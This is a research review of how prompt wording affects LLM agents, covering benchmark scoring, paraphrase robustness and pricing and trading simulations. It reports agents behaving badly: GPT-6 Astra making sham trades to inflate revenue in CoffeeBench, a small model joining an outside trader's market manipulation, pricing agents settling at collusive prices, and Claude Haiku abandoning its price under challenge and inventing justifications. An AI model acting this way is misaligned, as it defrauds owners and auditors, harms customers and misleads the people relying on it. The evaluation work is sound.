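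Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. With the judge, the range was probably under two percentage points. The published range of 0.17 can't be right given a standard deviation of 0.005, and may be a misprint for 0.017. The accuracy of two older models also varied much less with the judge, so the improvement wasn't only due to newer models being better.

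The study also measured whether different templates ranked the models in the same order, where 1 means an identical order:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | Scoring by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result shows that a language-model judge isn't essential. The rigid program for that benchmark could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and it was as stable as the judge.

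Rigid scoring therefore produced much of the measured sensitivity, but not all of it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four models still changed considerably with the template. People also marked answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues take the other 73% as evidence that templates matter little. But gains and losses can cancel out in average accuracy, and they may not cancel out for an agent making 52 linked decisions.

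This kind of error can't explain the losses in Akarlar's shop in the same way, because the simulator calculates profit from prices and sales and has no answer text to match. If the agent charged $50, the shop lost money no matter how it phrased its decision.

Text matching can still cause errors earlier, when the software turns the model's output into an action. If one wording leads the agent to write "fifty-nine dollars" and the software accepts only digits, the shop may keep last week's price. The profit figure would be correct, but it would reflect a formatting failure rather than a bad pricing decision. The tester should count unreadable actions in each scenario and rerun the affected years with a program that accepts more formats.

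This risk is greater for agents scored by the final state of a database. A customer may accept either of two flights, while the scoring program lists only one as correct. If a new wording makes the agent choose the other flight, the agent fails despite a valid result, just as "Fifty years" lost marks. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every acceptable final state and also checking parts of the database that the agent had no reason to change. Some of these tests also match text. τ-bench looks for required phrases in certain replies, and faults in text matching inflated scores by 5.2% on WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents.

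## How much does harmless rewording change what agents do?

Rewording a task without changing what it asks for can leave an agent's success rate unchanged or cut it in half. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the five most accurate agents in a 2026 comparison lost between 4% and 23% of their accuracy. The losses of around half come from small models trained on instructions with fixed phrasing. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a pricing agent, so the evidence below applies only indirectly to the shop.

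### Agents given reworded tasks

The broadest test is by Rabanser and colleagues, who compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and the agent's answer must exactly match a short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers and passes if it leaves the booking database in the right state. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

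GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task, imitating how people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals, sentence fragments and typos. For example, a formal question about the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On τ-bench, the simulated customer used the new style throughout the conversation.

The table shows the capped paraphrase ratio, which is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals. The Princeton team publishes its results on a dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The Gemini figures are from Princeton's *Provider* page on Google, and the GPT-5.5 figures are from its *Benchmark* page on GAIA and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

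| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA ratio | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.83 |

A ratio of 0.88 means that Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from about 79% to 70% on GAIA. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 47% to 32%. Across all 15 models, the GAIA ratios ran from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82.

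Most of these drops are too large to be chance. The published run-to-run consistency scores imply a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 for the GAIA ratios in the table and 0.03 to 0.06 for the τ-bench ratios, which are based on far fewer tasks.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it handles rewording. On GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and the paraphrase ratio is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with 15 models. The agent that ranked first for overall reliability on GAIA had a paraphrase ratio of just 0.77. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a model from early 2024 has a perfect ratio of 1.00, but its accuracy is 20.5%, which left little room for rewording to lower it.

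Some of the rewordings also changed the task slightly. One version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which does part of the agent's work. In an example from a stronger rewording level, which the main results don't use, a traveller with three checked bags instead mentions having "a few bags with me", three in total. Some of those could be hand luggage, so an airline agent might book the wrong number of checked bags and fail the task.

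### Is wording a bigger problem than broken tools?

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when the questions were reworded. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since rewording a question, unlike breaking a tool, creates no real obstacle.

But the tool test was much milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a failure reaches the agent is therefore

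0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about one call in 50. An agent that makes ten calls would usually see no failures at all. The rewording, on the other hand, was there from the start of every run. The experiment is good evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show that wording matters more than unreliable tools.

### How much room the task leaves

Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The average ratio was 0.82 on GAIA and about 0.90 on τ-bench, according to combined figures from Princeton for the latter.

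Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each task gives the agent. An airline agent has few tools, so two phrasings of a request to change a flight tend to lead to the same few calls. A GAIA agent that interprets a reworded question slightly differently may start with a different web search, open different pages and get further from the answer with each step.

This is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern:

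- **Scoring.** GAIA's exact matching could mark a correct answer wrong if the new wording led the agent to format it differently. τ-bench mostly checks the database.
- **Conversation.** An airline agent can ask the simulated customer what an unclear message means. A GAIA agent has only the question.
- **Familiarity.** Copies of the GAIA questions and answers are online. The researchers blocked common copies during the test, but a model may have seen the original wording in training and done better on it for that reason.

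Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't fit the explanation either. Their ratios were slightly lower on τ-bench than on GAIA, although both differences could be due to chance. A cleaner test would vary the number of tools in one benchmark while keeping its questions and scoring the same.

The shop falls somewhere between the two. Its agent makes only two decisions a week, but it can choose any price and its tools don't point it to a good one. It does see sales figures every week and could use them to correct an early misreading.

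### Typos do more damage than paraphrases

The Princeton rewordings mixed typos with new phrasing, so the results can't show which of the two hurt the agents. Romanou and colleagues tested the two separately, though on single questions without tools. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score fell from the original questions to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

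| Model | Typos and word spacing | Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Clean paraphrases hardly affected any of these models except GPT-5. Typos and spacing errors reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance about 17 times as much as paraphrases did. The study's headline drop of about 21% came from adding stray characters around the smallest Llama model's prompt. A manager who writes carefully but phrases instructions differently each month is therefore a much smaller risk than these figures suggest.

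GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have turned the questions into standard prose that models handle well, so paraphrases written by people could be harder. Each figure is also for the worst of several variants, so chance exaggerates every column a little.

In two large open-weight models, accuracy also fell more or less steadily as the number of typos grew. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. The effect also depended on the order in which the researchers applied the two changes.

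These effects can change which model looks best. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, even two nearly equal models swapping places, so the rank correlations are more informative. They were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks.

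### An agent that knows a synonym but doesn't act on it

For some agents, changing one noun hurts performance more than restructuring the sentence. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Its instructions follow fixed templates such as "put a book in sidetable". The agent sees only part of its surroundings at a time and has to open drawers and cabinets to find things.

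The researchers reworded 226 instructions in 29 ways each, which gave 6,554 new ones. Nine of the 29 rewordings change how the request is phrased, for instance by turning it into a question or a statement of need. Two change the names of the objects, by adding a word ("hardcover book") or substituting a synonym ("novel"). The other 18 combine one change of each kind.

The tests covered five general models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, plus small Qwen2.5 models trained on these chores with other researchers' reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and adjusts to what succeeds. GiGPO and PPO in the table are two of those methods.

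| Agent | Success, original wording | Success, reworded | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 80.7% | 63.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1% | 60.1% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with PPO | 56.5% | 27.1% | 52.0% |

Training on the fixed templates inflated the 7B agent's lead over Qwen3-14B, a model twice its size. The lead was 13.7 points with the original wording and 1.7 points with the new wordings.

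Adding a word to an object's name did little harm, as did most changes to the request. But when the instruction contained a synonym, the trained 7B models typically succeeded less than 20% of the time.

These small models usually recognize synonyms, such as "novel" for "book", so missing vocabulary is probably not the main reason rewording affects them. When Kim and colleagues gave the models the full list of object names and asked which one a synonym meant, the trained 7B models were right almost 80% of the time, about as often as before training. Guessing would have been right 1.2% of the time.

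The trained agents failed at a later stage, when they had to take the object they needed. When they could see it, they took it more than 90% of the time if the instruction used its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time if it used a synonym. An agent told to find a novel sees a book and has to decide whether to take it or look for something labelled "novel" in an unopened drawer. In training, the name in the instruction had always matched the label exactly, so waiting for an exact match had always worked.

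Kim and colleagues then wrote a small program that replaces the synonym with the closest label the agent has seen, once a better match seems unlikely. It raised the GiGPO-trained 7B model's overall success rate from 61.8% to 77.4% without changing the agent. This supports their diagnosis, because the program only linked the two names.

A pricing agent could have the same problem if its tool is called "promotion" and the owner writes "markdown". A current frontier model would probably connect the two words, but this experiment can't confirm that, because the largest model tested had 24 billion parameters.

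Not all of the 29 types are strictly harmless rewordings. For example, "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" counts as an instruction to put the book there, but an agent could reasonably check the table and answer "no". Questions and hints caused the largest drops among the changes to the request.

### Does a bigger or newer model help?

Within one family of models, larger models are often less affected by rewording, but size is an unreliable guide when comparing models from different developers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on office work based on 420 invented IT problems. The models summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents, and extracted details from requests.

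For each altered prompt, GPT-4.1 judged whether the new answer differed in content from the original one. If it did, the researchers checked whether its quality had changed too. The robustness score is

score = 1 − (share of answers with changed content) × (share of those with changed quality).

If half of the answers change in content and 30% of those also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85%.

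The researchers also ran the same prompt twice to see how much the answers varied without rewording. In the table, "general edits" are changes to spelling, punctuation, spacing, capitals, phrasing and tone.

| Model | Same prompt twice | General edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 93.5 | 88.2 | 5.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 5.8 |
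| Gemma 3 4B | 93.5 | 79.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 16.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 8.8 |

Even with identical prompts, the average robustness score was about six points short of perfect. General edits lowered it by another nine points. Bogavelli and colleagues report drops of up to 40 points, but the largest gap in their main results is for Llama 3.1 8B when the answer had to be in a different language from the source text. That is a harder task, and few people would call it a rewording. The score also falls whenever answer quality changes, even for the better, so a 40-point drop does not mean that quality fell by 40 points.

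Across all kinds of change, the GPT-5 family improved with size, from 84.4 for the smallest version to 91.0 for GPT-5.2. But two models with 8 billion parameters were near opposite ends of the ranking. Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 69.5. Ministral also beat the 120-billion-parameter GPT OSS, which scored 87.3, but that lead is uncertain because GPT OSS's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Variation between runs can't explain the much larger gap between the two small models, so something in how the developers trained them must matter a great deal.

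Newer agents seem to handle rewording better. GPT-5.2 has a paraphrase ratio of 0.87 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.5, released about four months later, reached 1.00. Accuracy also rose, from 60.3% to 79.5%. Google's two 2026 models had higher GAIA ratios than its two 2025 models. These results don't include models released in the second half of 2026, so current agents may be better still.

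Reasoning before answering makes a model only slightly less sensitive to wording. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, its accuracy rose, but three kinds of word-level damage still lowered it by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the reasoning.

### When wording makes almost no difference

Other researchers have found very little sensitivity. In Fish and colleagues' test of how models choose between money now and money later, differences between models explained nearly all of the variance, and differences between prompts explained only 0.31%. Measured in standard deviations, the differences between models were about 18 times as large as those between prompts. NVIDIA also reported, in its paper on Nemotron 3 Nano, that changing the prompt moved some models' benchmark scores by about a point or less.

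These results are compatible with the large drops elsewhere. Choosing between two sums of money is a single decision with two possible answers, and a detail such as the user's name is no reason to change the answer. A GAIA agent makes a chain of decisions, and the rewording applies to the question itself. The models' choices in the money test also differed so much from one another that even a noticeable effect of wording would have been a small share of the total variation.

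A benchmark average can also stay steady when gains and losses from rewording cancel out. A shop owner can't rely on this, because the shop has one agent and usually one instruction.

So an agent is likely to be stable if it uses a recent model, the text is clean, the new wording is close to that of its tools, and the task has few reasonable courses of action. A pricing agent built on a 2026 frontier model would meet most of these conditions. On this evidence, swapping the two halves of the neutral instruction should usually change its results much less than the volume-biased instruction changed the GPT-4o agent's. Careless typing could plausibly cause a loss of about 10%.

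### How a small change in wording becomes a different action

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (April 2026) analyzes the effect of rewording mathematically. It treats the model as a function and takes its Taylor expansion around the prompt.

A model turns its prompt into a long list of numbers, x. Let f(x) be the score it gives to one possible next token. If a rewording shifts the list by δ, then for small shifts

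f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ.

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how quickly the score changes as each number in the list changes. In this approximation, the size of the change in score can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the length of the shift:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ × ‖δ‖.

A rewording therefore has little effect if the model represents both wordings with nearly the same numbers, or if the changed numbers barely affect the score. The formula doesn't include meaning, so the model can represent two sentences with very different numbers even if they mean the same to a person. A typo can increase the difference by breaking a familiar word into unusual pieces.

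A change in score is more likely to change the agent's action when the decision was close. Suppose the shop agent is choosing between keeping its price and cutting it, at a temperature of 1, and a rewording raises the score for cutting by 0.2 relative to keeping.

| Lead of "keep" over "cut" before rewording | Chance of a cut before | Chance of a cut after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.0% |
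| 3 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The same rewording adds five percentage points to the chance of a price cut when the options are tied, but only one point when the agent strongly prefers to keep its price. This fits the experiments, where wording mattered least for choices with an obvious answer. If the options were tied every week of the year, the shop would make between two and three extra price cuts.

The approximation holds only for small shifts, and replacing "book" with "novel" may not be a small shift. A rewording can also change the number of tokens, and then the two lists of numbers no longer line up. The formula covers only a single step, but an extra price cut in one week affects the agent's later decisions.

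## What do agents do when instructions lean toward one target?

An instruction that favors one target can change an agent's prices, multiply its trading or lead it to fake revenue. Some of these agents were doing what the prompt asked, such as those that sold goods at a loss when revenue was the only measure of success. The clearest evidence of sensitivity to wording comes from smaller models that changed their answers even though the goal and the relevant facts stayed the same.

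### A few phrases about profit or volume

Before *EconEvals*, Fish had studied how wording affects prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) compares two prompts that both make long-run profit the agent's top priority. Two firms sell similar products, and a separate GPT-4 agent sets each firm's price over 300 periods. The agents can communicate only through their prices. Each sees both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and writes notes for its next turn.

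The profit wording adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". Under the volume wording, the agent may try "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data and should settle on a strategy only once it is confident. This wording also includes a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

With the unit cost scaled to $1, the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, is $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the two firms' combined profit, is $1.92. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged $1.69 in the 21 runs with the volume wording. The 21 runs with the profit wording had substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits close to the monopoly level. Chance alone would produce a price gap this large less than once in 100,000 experiments.

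The reminder about volume told the agents nothing new. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether undercutting a rival usually sells more, they consistently answered yes. The experiment's demand formula shows how a true statement can still be costly advice:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit per period | B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
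| $1.70 | $1.92 | $41 | $22 |
| $1.70 | $1.70 | $30 | $30 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |

Firm A gains $7 a period by undercutting while firm B keeps its price, but both firms end up worse off if B follows.

An owner therefore could not tell which wording would earn more without knowing the rival's wording. In a further test, one firm used the profit wording and the other used the volume wording, and the agent with the volume wording charged less and earned more. Customers would prefer both firms to use the volume wording.

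The volume wording contains real instructions to take risks and keep exploring, so it's hard to call this pure fragility. An auction experiment by the same researchers better isolates the effect of emphasis. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments, and the other a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true, and the rest of the instruction was identical. Over 12 runs with each prompt, the agents' profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second.

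The wording of the prompt seems to influence agents partly through their own notes. In the pricing experiment, agents given the volume wording wrote more about undercutting, while agents given the profit wording wrote more about keeping prices in a profitable range. Fish and colleagues then went back to early points in the saved runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence, and recorded its next price. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the price by about 4 cents on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents. An agent that reads its own notes every period can keep reinforcing an emphasis that began in the prompt.

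### The same comparison on other models

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices and profits under the profit wording. Prices ended above the Nash level in 76% of runs with the profit wording but only 29% of runs with the volume wording, where the average price was below the Nash level. When both firms charge the same price below that level, either could earn more by raising its price alone. The two firms' prices were usually close together in Garra's runs, so agents that priced this low were probably giving up profit.

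With the same volume wording, GPT-4's average price was well above the Nash level and DeepSeek-V3.1's was below it. This is some evidence against Akarlar's conclusion that reliability depends on the components around the model, since both models received the same prompts and neither had a constraint checker or consequence predictor.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, gave nine models either a plain profit prompt or the same prompt with an added statement that a lower price may increase sales volume. GPT-5 kept its prices above the Nash level whether two or three firms were competing.

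Fish and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 with only the profit wording. Its price averaged $1.79 in February 2026, still well above the Nash price. High prices can therefore persist in a stronger model, but this result doesn't show how much the volume wording would change them.

### Sentences meant to lower prices

Adding a sentence to the prompt does not reliably counteract high prices, because models respond very differently to similar requests. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters charged an average of $1.67 when prompted to maximize profit.

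Also asking the agent to avoid collusion raised its average price to $1.90, close to the monopoly price, according to the same paper. The agent's profit fell, so the added request left both the firm and its customers worse off.

By contrast, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that a simple anti-collusion instruction drove prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, just above the cost of a unit and below the Nash price. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt reduced above-Nash pricing but didn't end it. So a manager who adds such an instruction can't assume that prices will fall, or that they will stop falling at a sensible level.

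Agents handle some changes to the goal much better. Keppo and colleagues told agents to maximize profit over either a long or a short period. Two agents given the long period charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while two given the short period charged roughly the competitive price. Economic theory predicts this difference, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to avoid a price war.

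A vaguer instruction about time had no visible effect on GPT-4's prices. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the volume wording that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was $1.685, compared with $1.689 without the statement, though the agents wrote more about price wars. This result is consistent with following the instruction, because the prompt did not specify how strong the preference for early profit should be, and a firm that discounts next month's profit by 1% should hardly change its prices.

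### A suggested price

Managers can also bias an agent's instructions by suggesting a price. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommendations for the launch price of a premium T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin and the price ranges of competing products. Without a suggested price, Claude Haiku's recommendations averaged $63.71 and GPT-5.4 Mini's averaged $56.97.

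The researchers then added a sentence attributing a suggested price to a source such as an intern, a manager or the consultancy McKinsey. In a second version, they waited for the model to answer, asked "Are you sure?" and then gave the suggestion. The table averages the results over all sources. The plausible suggestions differ between models because the researchers based them on each model's usual answer.

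| Suggested price, Claude Haiku / GPT-5.4 Mini | Average shift if suggested first, Claude Haiku | Average shift if suggested first, GPT-5.4 Mini | Adopted after one challenge, Claude Haiku | Adopted after one challenge, GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 | 83.5% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
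| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion came first, Claude Haiku behaved fairly sensibly. It moved a little under halfway toward $78 and almost ignored $1,000. Some movement toward a plausible price is reasonable, since a colleague may know something the brief leaves out. The model also gave more weight to sources with more expertise. Its average rose by $8.46 when McKinsey suggested $78, compared with $5.17 when an intern did.

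GPT-5.4 Mini's response is harder to defend. Its recommended price moved about $11 toward $70 no matter who suggested $70. When an intern suggested $58, close to the model's usual price, its average recommendation rose by $6.07 to roughly $63, away from the suggested price.

When asked "Are you sure?" and given a suggested price of $52 or $78, Claude Haiku switched to that price at least 97% of the time. The same suggestions moved its price only about halfway when they came before its first answer. In one exchange, it recommended $48, then heard that an intern favored $160. It switched to that price and wrote a new justification that placed the T-shirt among luxury brands.

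The suggestion carried the same information in both versions, so its timing and the challenge must explain the difference. This fragility could mislead a manager, who might mistake the new justification for independent support. After up to five challenges, Claude Haiku adopted $160 in 83% of conversations, but the below-cost price of $10 in only 13%. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted either price.

These models gave recommendations before the product went on sale, so they had no sales figures to weigh against the suggestion. An agent running a shop could notice that few people buy a $160 T-shirt. But if its manager questioned the price every week, an agent as easily swayed as Claude Haiku might keep returning to that price.

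### Pressure from a manager or a trading partner

Pressure from different people can change different parts of an agent's behaviour. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) cast Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, as a bank's silver trader and instructed it to serve clients, manage risk and maximize profit. Six times in each episode, a trader at another bank asked the model to help move the price of silver, and Margolin checked whether the model's trades went in the requested direction.

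In one experiment, the other trader mentioned a possible loss or gain in the requests, sometimes adding blame or credit for the agent. In another, the requests were neutral, but the agent's own management reported a $4 million loss or profit in a memo. Management warned in the loss memo that the desk would close after another loss, and promised expansion after another gain in the gain memo.

| Framing | Requests followed, trader's framing | Requests followed, management memo | Ounces traded per day before any chat, management memo |
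|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 3% | 18,000 |
| Loss | 25% | 0% | 349,000 |
| Gain | 10% | 17% | 217,000 |
| Blame | 33% | 10% | 341,000 |
| Credit | 18% | 3% | 180,600 |

The other trader's loss framing raised participation from 5% to 25%, and adding blame raised it to 33%. The agent can't be excused as following orders, because the other trader had no authority over it. In one episode, the other trader falsely claimed that both banks were losing money, although the accompanying market update showed that the agent held no silver and had made no loss that day. Participating also hurt the bank's clients, whose total simulated losses rose from $0.76 million under neutral wording to $2.81 million when the message added blame.

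The effect appeared mostly in the first two requests. Later requests may have been easier to refuse, or the framing may have worn off. All the episodes used the same order of requests, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The memos, by contrast, increased the agent's own trading by a factor of 10 to 19 without a detectable rise in participation. As Margolin notes, they changed the reported results and their consequences as well as the wording, so some response was legitimate. But trading rose sharply after reports of both a large loss and a large profit, which looks suspicious. The promised consequences may have influenced the agent more than the results did.

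The evidence that memos don't increase participation is weak. Each memo was tested in only five episodes, and Margolin estimates that even ten episodes would reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. The rise from 3% to 17% under the gain memo could be a real effect or chance.

The result for the other trader's framing may not apply to other models either. Ministral 3 14B followed 27% of requests under neutral wording and between 13% and 33% under the four framings, which had no clear effect in five episodes each. Both models are far weaker than the leading agents of late 2026.

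### When revenue replaces profit

Replacing the goal altogether can make even a frontier agent cheat. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which agents run six firms, including two competing roasters. Normally each agent tries to maximize its own net income. In the main 90-day runs with that goal, none of the eight models tested traded with the rival roaster or messaged it.

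The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They made revenue the only measure of success, told the agents they would be replaced if they missed the target, and let them choose how to reach it. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two firms sold goods to each other at inflated prices in all three runs, so both recorded revenue without doing any useful business.

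Whether sham trades took place depended as much on the rival as on the instruction. When GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, they took place in all three runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro running the other, and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused every proposal, so a test with it as the only rival would have recorded no sham trades even though GPT-6 Astra proposed them.

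Adding either of two sentences to the prompt stopped the trades. One warned that an external auditor would report any trade not made at a market price. The other prohibited recording revenue from transactions without economic substance. The table shows averages for one of the two GPT-6 Astra roasters.

| Prompt | Runs with sham trades | Revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
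| With audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| With prohibition | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

Three runs per prompt is very few, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the nine runs were going to contain sham trades and neither added sentence had any effect, the probability that all three would be runs without an added sentence is 1 in 84.

The fall in revenue is misleading, because most of the original revenue was probably fake. In one run, sham trades added about $30,000 to each firm's revenue. If the other runs were similar, the original real sales were only about $4,500, and the added sentence nearly quadrupled them. The agents did this by selling real goods below cost, and still missed the target on average.

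The agents incurred those losses by following the prompt, which described profit as irrelevant to the evaluation. A cross-scenario test that scored these runs on profit would measure a goal the prompt had explicitly excluded.

The sham trades are a harder case. The prompt left the method open, but few owners would take that as permission for accounting fraud, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not take it that way. GPT-6 Astra's honesty depended on the prompt mentioning an audit or a prohibition, and a safe agent shouldn't need that reminder.

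*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios that can be used to investigate such cases, each with one version that orders the agent to achieve a result and another that only describes what depends on that result. An agent that breaks rules only in the first version may be following orders too literally, while one that also breaks them in the second is choosing to do so without an order. CoffeeBench's revenue prompt combined an order, a threat and a single measure of success, so it's unclear which of these led to the cheating.

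The agents' behavior also depended on the accounting rules. With a net-income target of $8,000, two GPT-6 Astra roasters made sham trades in all three runs when the simulator counted unsold goods at their inflated value, but in only one of three when it corrected that value at the end. The correction made the trades unprofitable, although the agents then tried to exploit the market prices used to calculate it.

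### When a persuasive story changes almost nothing

Emotional pressure barely changes some decisions. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested six models on grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage. Each prompt stated the rules for the decision and included either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length. For example, a loan applicant might describe severe hardship when the rules based the decision only on credit score and debt.

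Over 12,113 responses, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +2.1). When the researchers changed the relevant evidence, 84.4% of responses were correct, so the models weren't just giving fixed answers. Three smaller models also remained fairly stable without an instruction to ignore the story; their approval rate changed by −2.7 points (interval −5.8 to +0.4).

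This is evidence against the idea that any persuasive language will sway an agent, but there is less of it than the number of responses suggests. The 162 prompts came from only nine basic scenarios, and the researchers ran each prompt 20 times at temperature zero, where repeated answers tend to be nearly identical and so add little evidence. Chun and Elkins also report that the models were 110 to 300 times more resistant to framing than people, but they took the human figures from earlier studies instead of testing people on the same cases.

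As with harmless rewording, instructions that favor one target probably matter less when the task leaves the agent little choice. If a loan requires a certain credit score, a sad story can't change the answer, but a prompt that asks for long-run profit leaves many prices defensible. The low end of the T-shirt experiment fits this explanation. Claude Haiku went along with almost every plausible price the instructions favored, but it usually rejected $10, which the brief made plainly unprofitable.

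## Is reliance on prompt engineering a sign of fragility?

An agent that does well only under carefully chosen wording is fragile if other people will later edit its instructions without retesting it, but it can be dependable if one person writes the prompt, tests it and doesn't change it. Akarlar's conclusion that architecture, not prompt engineering, determines reliability is therefore too broad, though it has a serious argument behind it.

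### The argument

Akarlar doesn't set the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent does well only under certain wordings.
2. In use, the wording will vary, because managers, customers and later edits change it.
3. Nobody can check every wording in advance.
4. So good results under the chosen prompt do not predict results in use.

The first premise is easy to overstate. An agent relies on prompt engineering if it performs poorly with an ordinary instruction and well with a carefully crafted one. Akarlar's LLM-only agent doesn't quite fit that description, since it earned $1.34 million under a plain neutral instruction, although it did poorly under a bad one.

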